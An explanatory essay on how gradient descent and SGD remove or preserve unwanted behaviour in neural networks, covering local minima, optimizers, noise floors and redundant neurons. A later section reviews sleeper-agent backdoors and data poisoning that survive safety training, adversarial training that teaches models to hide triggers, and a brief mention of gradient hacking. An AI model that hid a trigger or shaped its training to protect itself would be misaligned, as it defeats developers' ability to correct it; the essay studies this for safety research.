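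One or two extra neurons helped a lot by opening up directions out of many of the traps, though the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. In a separate comparison of training methods in the same paper, plain gradient descent reached the perfect copy in 77.5% of runs with 19 neurons, and in 99.5% when it also trained the weights on the neurons' outputs.

Extra width doesn't always remove bad local minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and three neurons for which such minima exist however wide the student is. They also proved that a learned linear skip connection, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs straight to the output, removes these minima if the student is at least as wide as the teacher and both networks meet certain conditions on their weights. A network's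 design can therefore matter as much as its size. But we can't infer from the existence of a bad minimum how often training ends there.

Some writers on AI risk go further than the claim that traps are rare and suggest that gradient descent may reach distant good solutions almost regardless of its route, because in so many dimensions there is usually some path. They cite networks that first memorised their training examples and later switched to a general rule, which had been developing in the parameters well before it affected the answers. The slope led towards the general rule from early on, so gradient descent didn't have to cross a barrier. This is good evidence that gradient descent can travel far by following a small slope, but it isn't evidence of what happens when there is no slope to follow.

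Gradient descent may end at a bad local minimum even when there is a path out along which the loss never rises. *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (2025) studies networks whose neurons raise their inputs to a power. If these networks are wide enough, every bad local minimum has such a path. Yet bad minima exist at any width, and gradient descent from a random starting point has a positive probability of reaching one.

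A single squaring neuron shows how both can be true. Its output is a × w² for an input of 1, and the target is 1, so the loss is (a × w² − 1)². From a = −1 and w = 0.5, gradient flow shrinks w to 0 and leaves a at about −0.94, with a loss of 1. The loss could still fall if a rose above zero while w stayed at 0, and w then grew. But the loss doesn't change during the first part of this path, so gradient descent doesn't follow it.

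A training run can appear to have reached a local minimum when its loss is still falling very slowly. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained small networks on a range of regression problems and found that many runs entered long channels where the loss falls extremely slowly while some parameters grow without limit. The losses of these runs were similar to those of runs that had reached ordinary minima. In networks without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), 10% to 30% of runs ended with duplicate neurons, and so performed no better than a smaller network. Adding bias terms removed almost all of these cases.

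Bad minima can also be common without trapping many training runs. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) found many bad minima in phase retrieval, the task of recovering a signal from the sizes of measurements without their signs, but simple descent methods didn't often get trapped in them. *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes a similar pattern in neural networks, which have exponentially many local minima but also wide clusters of good solutions that attract many training algorithms.

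The randomness of SGD may also help. In *An Alternative View*, Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018) treat SGD as descent on a smoothed version of the loss, in which narrow dips disappear. They prove that SGD gets close to a good solution with constant probability if the gradients, averaged over the neighbourhood of each point, pull towards that solution. Their measurements suggest that neural networks often have this property locally.

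Together, these results make it plausible that training seldom gets badly stuck in large networks. But the proofs apply to simplified or extremely wide networks, and most of the experiments used small ones. A language model can also reach a low overall loss and still have a few behaviours that raise it slightly, so good performance doesn't rule out minor cases of getting stuck.

### How practical training departs from the ideal

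Most developers don't use plain gradient descent. Many use momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients:

velocity = 0.9 × old velocity + gradient

With momentum, the update follows the velocity instead of the gradient. If a parameter has a slope of 1 for one step and zero afterwards, it keeps moving and ends up travelling ten times as far as it would have without momentum. Velocity therefore carries over between steps, and the loss can rise for a while when a parameter overshoots.

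Adam, a widely used method, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter. It sets each step size by dividing a shared learning rate by the typical size of that parameter's recent slopes. Two parameters with steady slopes of 3 and 0.01 therefore move by about the same amount, whereas in steepest descent the first would move 300 times as far.

Two of Millidge's properties therefore don't hold for much of modern training. The argument still holds in a weaker form, because a parameter with a steady slope still moves downhill, and a run on the full data set can only settle where the slopes are zero. Rescaling may even speed up removal, and Millidge recommends better methods of this kind for badly conditioned regions, where the loss is very steep in some directions and so flat in others that a harmful circuit might last.

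His other exceptions include gradient clipping. Developers usually scale down any gradient whose size exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1, a gradient of size 50 produces an update one-fiftieth as large as it would without clipping, so a circuit with very large parameters could take many steps to change.

Averaging over a minibatch can also hide the harm a circuit does, if the circuit raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others. If these effects cancel over the whole data set, this is another case of harm tied to benefit, and the gradient would be zero even without minibatches.

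Some networks also contain operations that block the backward pass, such as rounding. If a network rounds a parameter of 2.3 to 2 before using it, a tiny change to the parameter doesn't change the loss, so the slope is zero even if a value of 1 would give a lower loss. Millidge thinks developers could detect most of these problems without understanding the network's circuits, since they know where such operations are, can record when clipping occurs and can measure the curvature. He makes an exception for effects that cancel across a minibatch.

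His argument also assumes that the model's outputs don't affect its later training data. In reinforcement learning they do, because the agent's actions determine which situations it learns from. The loss then changes for a second reason:

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² + change due to new data

The added term can be positive, so the loss no longer has to fall. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* gives a harmless example from language models. People repost a model's funny outputs online, developers collect them as training data, and the model learns to produce more like them.

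Finally, the proofs describe where training would end if it continued indefinitely. According to the same essay, developers often stop training very large models well before that, because continuing would use computation inefficiently. The gradient is not yet zero when they stop, so the finished model may still have behaviour that further training would have weakened.

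## How long removal takes: small costs, noisy gradients and rare triggers

How much of a behaviour is left when training stops depends on how much the behaviour raises the loss, how noisy the gradient updates are and how often the behaviour occurs.

### Half-lives

Let h be the strength of a wasteful behaviour, so that h = 0 means it has gone. Suppose it adds this much to the loss:

cost = ½ × c × h²

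The number c sets how expensive the behaviour is. A parabola like this is a reasonable first guess, because most smooth losses look like one close to a minimum. The slope is c × h, so with a learning rate of η (eta), one update gives:

new h = h − η × c × h = (1 − ηc) × h

Each step removes the same fraction of what is left of h, so h shrinks towards zero but never exactly reaches it. With η = 0.01 and c = 1, that fraction is 1%, and h halves in about 69 steps. After 690 steps, it is about a thousandth of its initial value. With the same η and c = 0.001, each step removes one part in 100,000, and h takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

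*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used a 6.9-billion-parameter language model for some of its experiments. The model was halfway through training after 71,000 steps, so a full run would be 142,000 steps. Over that many steps, plain gradient descent with η = 0.01 would leave nothing measurable of the behaviour with c = 1, but about 24% of the behaviour with c = 0.001.

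For any c, a behaviour that starts at h = 1 adds at most about 0.00006 to the loss after 142,000 steps. Behaviours that initially added more than this have shrunk by then, and those that initially added less never exceeded it. But this limit applies to each behaviour separately, and a network may have thousands of them. The loss is also a poor measure of how much people would mind a behaviour, which is one reason why Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* discusses slack, meaning how wasteful a model can be without much pressure against it.

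### Two weights in a row

Signals in a network usually pass through several layers, and this changes the calculation. Suppose a behaviour runs through two weights in sequence, so that its strength s is w₁ × w₂ and its cost is ½cs². The slope is c × s × w₂ for the first weight and c × s × w₁ for the second. In gradient flow, the strength then changes at this rate:

ds/dt = −c × s × (w₁² + w₂²)

If the two weights are equal, each square is equal to s, and the rate becomes −2cs². The quantity 1/s therefore grows steadily, by 2c per unit of time, which gives:

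s = s₀ / (1 + 2cs₀t)

Here s₀ is the starting strength, and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The behaviour now fades in proportion to 1/t instead of having a fixed half-life. With c = 1, η = 0.01 and a starting strength of 1, the approximate numbers of steps are:

| Strength left | One weight | Two equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 69 | 50 |
| 1/10 | 229 | 450 |
| 1/100 | 458 | 4,950 |
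| 1/1,000 | 687 | 49,950 |

The behaviour with two weights shrinks faster at first because both weights are moving. Later it shrinks much more slowly, because each weight's slope contains the other weight as a factor, and both are now small. The harmful signal in Millidge's argument, which passed through three parameters, slows down for the same reason. The first step weakened it by about 14%, but once each parameter is down to 0.1, a step of the same kind weakens it by only 1.5%.

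The 1/t formula is exact only for equal weights. With weights of 1.1 and 0.9, the squares differ by 0.4, and gradient flow preserves this difference. The sum of the squares therefore can't fall below 0.4, so the behaviour eventually decays exponentially, with a half-life of about 170 steps. If the squares differ by only 0.0001, as they might if both weights started near zero and grew together, the eventual half-life is almost 700,000 steps. In that case, the behaviour follows the 1/t formula for most of a realistic run.

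Xu and Du (2023) proved in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* that the final stages of training can be slow without such a neat arrangement. They studied a student network that learns to copy a single-neuron teacher. If the student also has one neuron, its loss falls exponentially. If it has two or more, its loss falls in proportion to 1/T³, where T is the number of steps, so ten times as much training leaves a thousandth of the loss. They proved that the loss falls no faster and no slower than this, assuming normally distributed inputs with enough dimensions and small random starting weights.

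The waste here comes from small differences in direction among the student's neurons. Each should point in the teacher's direction, but they deviate from it in slightly different ways, and Xu and Du showed that these differences shrink no faster than 1/T. The deviations cancel on most inputs and cause errors only on the few where some of the neurons are switched on and others off. As the neurons' directions become more similar, such inputs become rarer and the errors on them smaller, so gradient descent has less and less to correct. Extra neurons helped Huang and colleagues' student networks escape bad local minima, but here a single extra neuron makes the last part of training far slower.

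### The noise floor

These calculations use the exact gradient. With minibatches, the slope at each step also contains a random error, which averages out to zero over many steps. If σ (sigma) is the typical size of this error, an update becomes:

new h = (1 − ηc) × h − η × random error

The first term shrinks h and the second keeps disturbing it. In each step, the variance of h (its average squared distance from zero) is multiplied by (1 − ηc)² and then grows by η²σ². These effects balance at:

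spread of h = σ × √(η / (2c − ηc²)) ≈ σ × √(η / 2c)

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* for a loss with many such behaviours. With η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the spread is about 0.007 for c = 1 and about 0.22 for c = 0.001.

The behaviour with the smaller c ends up about 30 times as strong as the one with the larger c, although the noise is the same. The pull towards zero is c × h, so when c is tiny, h has to grow quite large before the pull offsets the noise. In both cases the noise adds an average of ησ²/4, or 0.000025, to the loss.

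At the noise floor, the remaining h comes from gradient noise, not the original behaviour. The noise pushes h in either direction, so its average over a long enough run is zero. For c = 1, h jitters rapidly, losing half of any disturbance within 69 steps. For c = 0.001, h drifts slowly and can stay on one side of zero for tens of thousands of steps. Someone who examined the finished model could easily mistake this drift for a stable behaviour.

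The formula also assumes that the noise is equally strong for cheap and expensive behaviours. That may overstate the spread of the cheap ones. If a behaviour is cheap because it seldom comes up, most minibatches contain no example of it and add no noise of their own to it. (Noise can also favour some networks over others with the same loss, which is a separate effect.)

Lowering the learning rate reduces the spread but slows removal. If η falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the spread shrinks by a factor of ten, to 0.0007 for the heavily penalised behaviour and 0.022 for the lightly penalised one. The half-lives become a hundred times as long, at about 6,900 and 6.9 million steps respectively. Developers commonly lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which removes the jitter from heavily penalised behaviours but leaves very lightly penalised ones roughly where they were. Larger minibatches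 avoid this trade-off. Using a hundred times as many examples per step makes σ ten times smaller without changing the half-life in steps, though each step needs a hundred times as much computation.

### Steep and flat directions in real networks

A real network has many values of c. Its parameters can change together in many combinations, called directions, and the curvature in each direction plays the role of c. In networks that sort inputs into classes, researchers usually find about as many sharply curved directions as classes, and a vast number of nearly flat ones. The speed of removal therefore depends on what gradient descent does in the flat directions.

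For some years, the evidence suggested that gradient descent did very little in flat directions, where the loss changes slowly. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that, soon after training starts, the gradient lies almost entirely in the steep directions, and proposed that most learning might happen there. If that were right, training would hardly change a behaviour that lies in a flat direction and raises the loss only slightly.

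Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the idea directly in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained three small networks, including a transformer that learned from 1,000 sentences, until the steep directions made up more than 95% of the gradient. They then continued each run in two ways. When they kept only the part of each update that lay in the steep directions, the loss stopped falling. When they kept only the small remainder, the loss fell as well as it had with full updates. The transformer had reached only about 69% accuracy on its training data when they made the switch, so the effect isn't limited to the last stage of training.

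They traced the misleading gradient to minibatch noise. When they switched from minibatches to the full data set, the steep part of the gradient almost vanished, and when they switched back it returned at once. Their explanation uses a loss with just two parameters:

loss = ½ × (1000x² + y²)

They started at x = y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.0001 and added noise that averages to zero. At this rate, x halves about every 7 steps and y about every 6,900, so x soon reaches its noise floor while y is still far from zero. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slope is 10 for x and 0.5 for y, so x accounts for 99.9% of the gradient. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, compared with 0.125 from y. Updates to x mostly correct errors from recent noise, so any lasting reduction in the loss has to come from y.

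The theory of Deng and colleagues implies that, in a single direction, a step lowers the expected loss only while h is above its noise floor. With the earlier values of η = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, a behaviour that starts at h = 1 falls to the size of its floor in about 500 steps in a steep direction (c = 1), but takes about 150,000 in a flat one (c = 0.001). For most of the run, updates therefore help only in the flat direction. Deng and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, there is a range of learning rates at which an update confined to the steep directions raises the expected loss and one confined to the flat directions lowers it. They tested the theory only in simulations of parabola-shaped losses, so the evidence about real networks comes from the experiments.

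Others have repeated the main result. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used only the flat part of each update from the first step, and often matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD. But many of its runs became unstable at larger learning rates, so the corrections in the steep directions are useful. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BSFA*, scaled the two parts separately in a small transformer. Larger steps in the steep directions made the loss spike without speeding up training much, while tripling the steps in the flat directions made training considerably faster. Tripling both made training break down. A practical version of the method trained two language models, with 72 million and 134 million parameters, about twice as fast as AdamW, a common variant of Adam.

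These results support the claim that removal is gradual. In these networks, gradient descent made most of its progress along small slopes, but slowly enough that deliberately speeding up movement along them made training faster. However, the experiments measured total loss and didn't track any particular wasteful behaviour, and much of the progress in flat directions presumably came from learning useful things.

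Common training methods already provide some of that push. Song and colleagues measured how far different methods move for each unit of gradient, in the first 1,000 steps of training a transformer:

| Method | Steep directions | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

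Momentum helps because successive steps in a steep direction tend to cancel, while those in a flat direction add up. At the rates in the last column, a behaviour with c = 0.001 would have a half-life of about 8,400 steps with momentum and 260 with full Adam, compared with 69,000 for plain gradient descent. These figures are rough because Adam's rate varied a lot even within the 1,000 steps and is an average over very many directions. Still, half-lives calculated for plain gradient descent may be far too long for models trained in other ways.

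### Cost times frequency

The loss is an average over the training data, so a behaviour that appears in only some of the examples counts for less. If it appears in a fraction p of them and costs ½ch² each time, its average cost is ½pch², and each step multiplies h by:

1 − η × p × c

The half-life depends on p and c only through their product. At η = 0.01, a behaviour with c = 1 that comes up once in a thousand examples has a half-life of about 69,000 steps, the same as one with c = 0.001 that comes up in every example. If the behaviour with c = 1 comes up only once in a million examples, its half-life is about 69 million steps.

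For instance, the model that overpredicts "However" has a slope of 0.04 at the start of each sentence. If one token in 20 starts a sentence, the average slope over all tokens is 0.002. If the model makes this mistake only in legal documents, and these make up 1% of the text, the average slope is 0.00002.

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analysed a simple language model that predicts each word from the previous one. With squared error as the loss, the curvature for each word equals that word's frequency. In ordinary text, the kth most common word appears about 1/k times as often as the most common one. If the learning rate is just high enough to correct the predictions after the most common word in one step, the errors after the 1,000th most common word take about 690 steps to halve, and those after the 30,000th take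 about 21,000.

Rarity matters less if the training method ignores the size of the slopes. Kunstner and Bach also analysed sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. To reach a low error, gradient descent needs a number of steps almost proportional to the size of the vocabulary, while sign descent needs a number proportional to its square root. For typical vocabulary sizes, they estimate that sign descent needs about 100 times fewer steps. But their calculation uses the full data set at every step. With minibatches, a behaviour that appears in one example in a million is missing from nearly every update, and rescaling has no effect when the slope is zero.

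Some older evidence suggests that frequency matters in this way in small networks too. Breuel (2015), in *On the Convergence of SGD Training of Neural Networks*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and tracked their predictions. Networks with different starting weights slowly became more alike, but even after 500 passes through the data, with an error of around 0.15%, two of them still showed traces of their starting weights. Breuel suggested that training consists of many almost separate problems, such as telling 4 from 9 or 0 from 8, and that the network improves on each at a rate set by how often relevant examples occur.

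Breuel illustrated this with a program that repeatedly picked one number from a list of 1,000 random numbers and reduced it by 10%. Traces of the starting values soon disappeared when the program picked all the numbers equally often, but they lasted very long, as they had in the networks, when it picked the number at position i with a probability proportional to 1/i. Breuel called his explanation tentative. The resemblance makes it plausible, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

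### Behaviour that training never triggers

If a behaviour never comes up in training, p is zero, and each step multiplies h by exactly 1. Suppose a model answers questions about the year 2093 with nonsense, and no training example mentions that year. Training then puts no direct pressure on the model to stop, however bad the nonsense is.

The behaviour can still change as a side effect of other updates, because different inputs share parameters. For a network with a single output, a small step on a training example x changes the output on another input x′ by approximately:

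−η × (slope of the loss with respect to the output on x) × overlap

The overlap is the sum, over all parameters, of the slope of the output on x times the slope of the output on x′. Suppose there are two parameters, and the output on x has slopes of 1 and 2. If the output on x′ has slopes of 3 and 0, the overlap is 3. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a loss slope of 0.5, the step lowers the output on x′ by 0.015. If the slopes on x′ are −2 and 1, the overlap is zero and the output on x′ stays the same. If they are −3 and 0, the output on x′ rises. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the version for language models that Ren and Sutherland introduced in 2024, which uses matrices instead of single numbers.

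A behaviour is well protected if it runs through a neuron that is silent on ordinary inputs. Many networks use neurons that output zero unless their weighted input is positive. If such a neuron becomes active only when a question mentions 2093, then on every other question the slopes of its own weights are zero, and so are the slopes of the weights that multiply its output. Those weights contribute nothing to the overlap. The neuron also depends on parameters in earlier layers, however, and other neurons use those too. Updates can therefore alter the signals that reach it, until it no longer responds to the year or starts to respond to something else. (Weight decay, where developers use it, also shrinks parameters that no example uses.)

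The overlap can change during training, so an input with no influence at first might gain some later. This may be fairly uncommon in fine-tuning, where a language model that has already learned from a large body of text is trained further. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

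There is also an argument that side effects should usually be strong. *AI Sleeper Agents* points out that a model trained against racist answers in English also avoids them in Spanish, in capital letters and on other days of the week. Without such generalisation, developers could not train models reliably. So one might expect training on ordinary questions to also improve the answers about 2093. The argument is reasonable for a mistake that the model makes for no particular reason, but weaker for behaviour that depends on telling two kinds of input apart, because a model that has already learned to treat questions about 2093 differently may go on doing so.

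### Sleeper agents and further training

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024), which tested whether the usual safety training would remove behaviour that the training didn't trigger. The researchers trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to behave normally unless a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. One version responded to the trigger by repeating a hostile phrase instead of answering.

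The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. It also survived adversarial training, in which a program searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so that they hid the behaviour better. We would expect this from gradient descent, because if the search finds inputs that set off the behaviour by mistake, a model can lower the loss on them by responding only to the real trigger, which leaves the behaviour intact.

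Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed results. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes five similar models, trained from Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which all initially showed the behaviour every time the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate removed all or most of it from four. The outcome depended on the model, the training method and how the researchers had first taught the behaviour, and some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original paper. The researchers also tested three models that other people had trained, and ordinary fine-tuning was enough to remove the behaviour from those.

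The pirate answers probably worked through side effects. The training never included the trigger, but the habit of talking like a pirate seems to have spread to prompts that did, where it displaced the hostile phrase. When the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the phrase came back, so the parameters that produced it were evidently still there. In several runs with ordinary fine-tuning, the behaviour faded early and then returned as the same training went on, which the researchers couldn't explain. A test soon after training may therefore give a false impression of success, even if the behaviour has disappeared at that point.

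Their results also differ from what the half-life calculation predicts. For a small ηc, tripling the learning rate should make removal about three times as fast. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, but needed more than ten times as many at 0.0001. Larger steps may take the model to a different solution, rather than along the same path faster. At the higher rates, the models also lost a fair amount of their ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, though the researchers expected that further training could restore most of it.

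Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then trained it on ordinary text without the trigger for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, although nothing in the new text penalised the behaviour. They did this with three versions of the model, which had seen the trigger in different proportions of their earlier training data, and the behaviour faded at a different speed in each.

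In one of the three cases, the behaviour at first became rarer faster than in another, but after 3,000 steps it was more common than in that other case. Two behaviours that start at the same strength and fade with fixed half-lives can't cross over like this, so a single half-life doesn't describe how such behaviour fades. Souly and colleagues declined to draw conclusions about the causes from only three cases. In this study and the Llama experiments, researchers had instilled the behaviour on purpose and trained it until it was almost perfectly reliable. A quirk that a model picks up by accident may well be easier to remove.

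## Redundant computation that leaves the loss unchanged

The claim that training never removes waste is strongest for duplicate neurons and idle circuits. The gradient is zero in any direction in which the loss is flat, so gradient descent doesn't push the network to remove them if it uses the full data set at every step and no weight decay. Few real training runs meet both conditions. Noise from minibatches can move the parameters along flat directions, which removes some redundancy.

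### Quantities that gradient descent leaves alone

When two neurons always produce the same output, and a later layer adds a times the first output to b times the second, only the sum a + b affects the loss. The loss therefore has the same slope with respect to a and b, so every update changes them equally. If the sum should be 2, and training starts with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, it ends with a = 1.4 and b = 0.6 (assuming the neurons' incoming weights stay fixed). Values of 2 and 0 would give the same loss and make the second neuron unnecessary, but the difference between a and b stays at 0.8. Minibatches don't help, since the slopes are equal on every example.

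Two weights in sequence keep the difference between their squares instead, as the small network with w₁ and w₂ did. This holds for any loss that depends only on the product w₁ × w₂, not just for the squared error. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to that product. Each weight's slope is then g times the other weight, so under gradient flow both squares change at the same rate, −2 × g × w₁ × w₂, and a lopsided pair stays lopsided. In each row of this table, the product starts at 0.3 and training raises it to 1:

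| Starting weights | w₁² − w₂² | Final weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0.1 | 8.99 | 3.02 and 0.33 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.91 | 1.25 and 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.11 | 1.03 and 0.97 |

The three networks compute the same function as each other at both the start and the end, but the first pair finishes with a sum of squares of 9.2, when 2 would be enough.

*Neural Mechanics* (2020) traces such constants to symmetries, meaning changes to the parameters that don't affect what the network computes. ReLU neurons, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have such a symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) uses the corresponding law for networks with one layer of ReLU neurons, which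 says that the square of each neuron's outgoing weight minus the sum of the squares of its incoming weights stays constant under gradient flow. The paper also describes neurons that come to output zero on every training example. Their weights then stop changing, so gradient flow can't remove these neurons or make them active again.

Real steps have a finite size, and each one multiplies the difference between the squares by 1 − η²g², where η is the learning rate. The first step of the network with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1 had η = 0.1 and g = 2, so the difference fell from 3 to 2.88. Further steps hardly change it, because g shrinks along with the error. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) derives conservation laws for transformers and some other networks, and shows that with a constant learning rate the total change in the conserved quantities grows no faster than η² times the number of steps.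 In its experiments, these quantities stayed roughly constant.

### How noise evens out lopsided weights

With minibatches, g varies randomly from step to step. Once the network has learned its task, g averages zero, but g² doesn't. An average step then multiplies the difference between the squares by:

1 − η² × (variance of g)

The two weights therefore slowly approach the same size. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) proved this for any loss with the scaling symmetry, using a continuous approximation of SGD. The effect resembles weight decay and adds to any weight decay that developers apply.

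The difference can shrink very slowly. If g typically varies by 0.1, the difference takes about 690,000 steps to halve at a learning rate of 0.01, so a run of 142,000 steps would remove only about 13% of it. At a learning rate of 0.1, it halves in about 6,900 steps, because the halving time is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate.

Not every kind of noise has this effect. When Ziyin and colleagues added independent random numbers to the weights, the difference between the squares grew without limit. Minibatch noise has the effect because it reaches both weights through the same g. The effect disappears if the network fits every training example perfectly, since g is then zero in every minibatch. In a larger network with two layers of weights, the layers became roughly, but not exactly, equal in size.

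In a circuit that doesn't affect the output, evening out the weights removes them. Suppose a network that sorts photos also receives each camera's serial number, which is irrelevant to the right answer. The number passes through weight w₁ in the first layer and w₂ in the second, and the loss is lowest when the product of the two weights is zero. From w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, gradient flow takes w₂ to zero and leaves w₁ at 0.87. The first layer still passes on the serial number, although the second no longer uses it. If the starting values are swapped, w₁ goes to zero instead.

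Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024), in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect*, compared the two training methods on this problem. Their result sounds as if minibatch SGD removes first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs and full-batch descent keeps them, but the contrast is narrower. They proved that in linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between the layers, both methods shrink these weights or leave them as they are. An average step multiplies such a weight by:

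- full data set: 1 − η × a × m
- minibatches: 1 − η × a × m − η² × a² × c² / (2b)

Here m is the average square of the irrelevant input, c depends on how much that square varies, and b is the number of examples in a minibatch. The number a measures how strongly the later layers respond to the neuron. Everything subtracted from 1 is a multiple of a, so the shrinking stops once the later layers no longer respond to the neuron.

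With the full data set, this usually happens too early. For networks in which each input has its own separate chain of weights, Beneventano and colleagues proved that the probability of clearing k irrelevant inputs out of the first layer is below 1/depthᵏ. With two layers and ten irrelevant inputs, that is less than one in a thousand because, as in the camera example, the first weight in each of the ten chains has to start out as the smallest in its chain.

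Minibatch SGD does clear the first layer in linear networks of this type, as long as the noise continues after the network has learned its task. The noise continues if some labels are wrong, if the network can't fit every example, or if the learning rate is high enough to make training unstable. With two layers, the number of steps this takes grows in proportion to b/η².

ReLU networks are less predictable, and some of their weights on irrelevant inputs can grow. Without weight decay, the weights on an input never change if that input is zero in every training example, like the corner pixels in a standard dataset of handwritten digits. So even in this simple setting, minibatch noise removes only redundancy that the training data activates.

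### Neurons that vanish or merge

Noise can also eliminate whole neurons, which Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call *Stochastic Collapse*. It depends on states that SGD can't leave. If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, they have identical slopes on every example, so they remain identical. If all of a neuron's weights are zero, and it outputs zero when its input is zero, its slopes are also zero and it stays off. A network with random starting weights begins in neither state, but noise can draw it towards either.

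It can do so because the noise that moves the network away from such a state gets weaker close to it. Let d be the distance between the weights of two nearly identical neurons. Near d = 0, noise changes d by a random percentage of its current value. Suppose each step multiplies d by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies d by 0.9, so after 100 steps d is typically down to about 0.5% of its initial value, even though the average factor per step is 1.05.

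The loss gradient may push the neurons apart, since two different neurons can often fit the data better than two copies. Chen and colleagues showed that the neurons still merge if the noise is strong enough compared with this push, and that the strength of the noise depends on the learning rate divided by the minibatch size. SGD can therefore settle at a saddle point or a local maximum of the loss. The proofs that gradient descent avoids saddle points don't rule this out, because they assume steps without minibatch noise.

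In this case, training removes something that would have lowered the loss. Ganguli (2023), one of the researchers, explained in the talk *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)* that a collapsed network could always reduce its training error by letting the merged neurons specialise, but the collapsed network can do better on new data.

The researchers also found collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many layers contained large groups of neurons with nearly the same weights. Higher learning rates typically left fewer distinct neurons, while the effect of minibatch size was complicated. In VGG-16, the share of distinct neurons dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 channels to 512, which suggests that the merging used up spare capacity.

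This is good evidence that SGD can simplify what a network computes, but SGD doesn't always remove the redundant parts. A neuron whose weights collapse to zero stops contributing to the output. If fifty neurons instead collapse to the same set of weights, the network has forty-nine copies it doesn't need, and plain gradient descent can't remove them.

### Drift towards regions with less noise

Two years earlier, johnswentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, had argued for a more general tendency. He compared SGD to a grain of pollen in water that is warmer on one side. Water molecules knock the grain around more in the warm part, so it soon leaves, but it moves slowly in the cold part and stays longer. For a single parameter, his formula for the resulting drift is:

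drift = −½ × (learning rate / minibatch size) × (slope of the gradient's variance)

If the variance rises from left to right, the parameter tends to drift left, even where the loss is flat. The essay reports no experiments. Its author suspected that this drift would favour modular networks, with separate parts for separate features of the environment, but he had little theory or evidence for this.

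In the comments, Steven Byrnes doubted that differences in random motion always cause a drift. Air molecules move less freely inside a pile of rocks than in the open part of a room, yet at a constant temperature the air is equally dense in both places. johnswentworth answered with a random walk between numbered positions. If the walker leaves one position at twice the rate it leaves the neighbouring one, it spends half as much time there. The rock pile differs because air enters and leaves it at the same rate, whereas hot air enters a cold region faster than cold air leaves it. Byrnes accepted this. SGD seems closer to the random walk, because the size of each step depends on the gradient where the step begins.

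*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) gives mathematical support for the idea in networks with symmetries. It shows that noise moves the quantities that would otherwise stay constant in the direction that reduces the total noise in the gradient. For two weights in sequence, the total noise is the variance of g times (w₁² + w₂²), which is smallest for a given product when the weights are equal.

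The drift does nothing to a circuit whose parameters have zero slope on every example, because the circuit adds no noise to the gradient that the drift could reduce. Another commenter, adamShimi, raised a related worry about gradient hacking, that SGD might favour a model that could protect itself by making its gradient nearly the same on every example.

The essay *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* tested how flat directions affect SGD, using losses with only one or two parameters. In one experiment, the lowest points of the loss formed a line, and one point was flatter than the others. Although the loss was the same all along the line, SGD zigzagged to the flattest point. Noise kept pushing the parameters slightly off the line, and the slope there led them both back to the line and towards the flattest point.

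In another experiment, the loss also had no curvature across the line. The noise then died out close to the line, and the runs got stuck wherever they approached it. Their distance from the flattest point stayed constant, although no barrier blocked them. The essay explains this by calculating that, in its models, the noise near such a point is proportional to the curvature of the loss. The models are tiny, and large networks may behave differently. Still, the two results fit the rest of the evidence that noise can move a network along a flat direction if the loss curves in some other direction, but has little effect where small changes to the network barely affect the loss.

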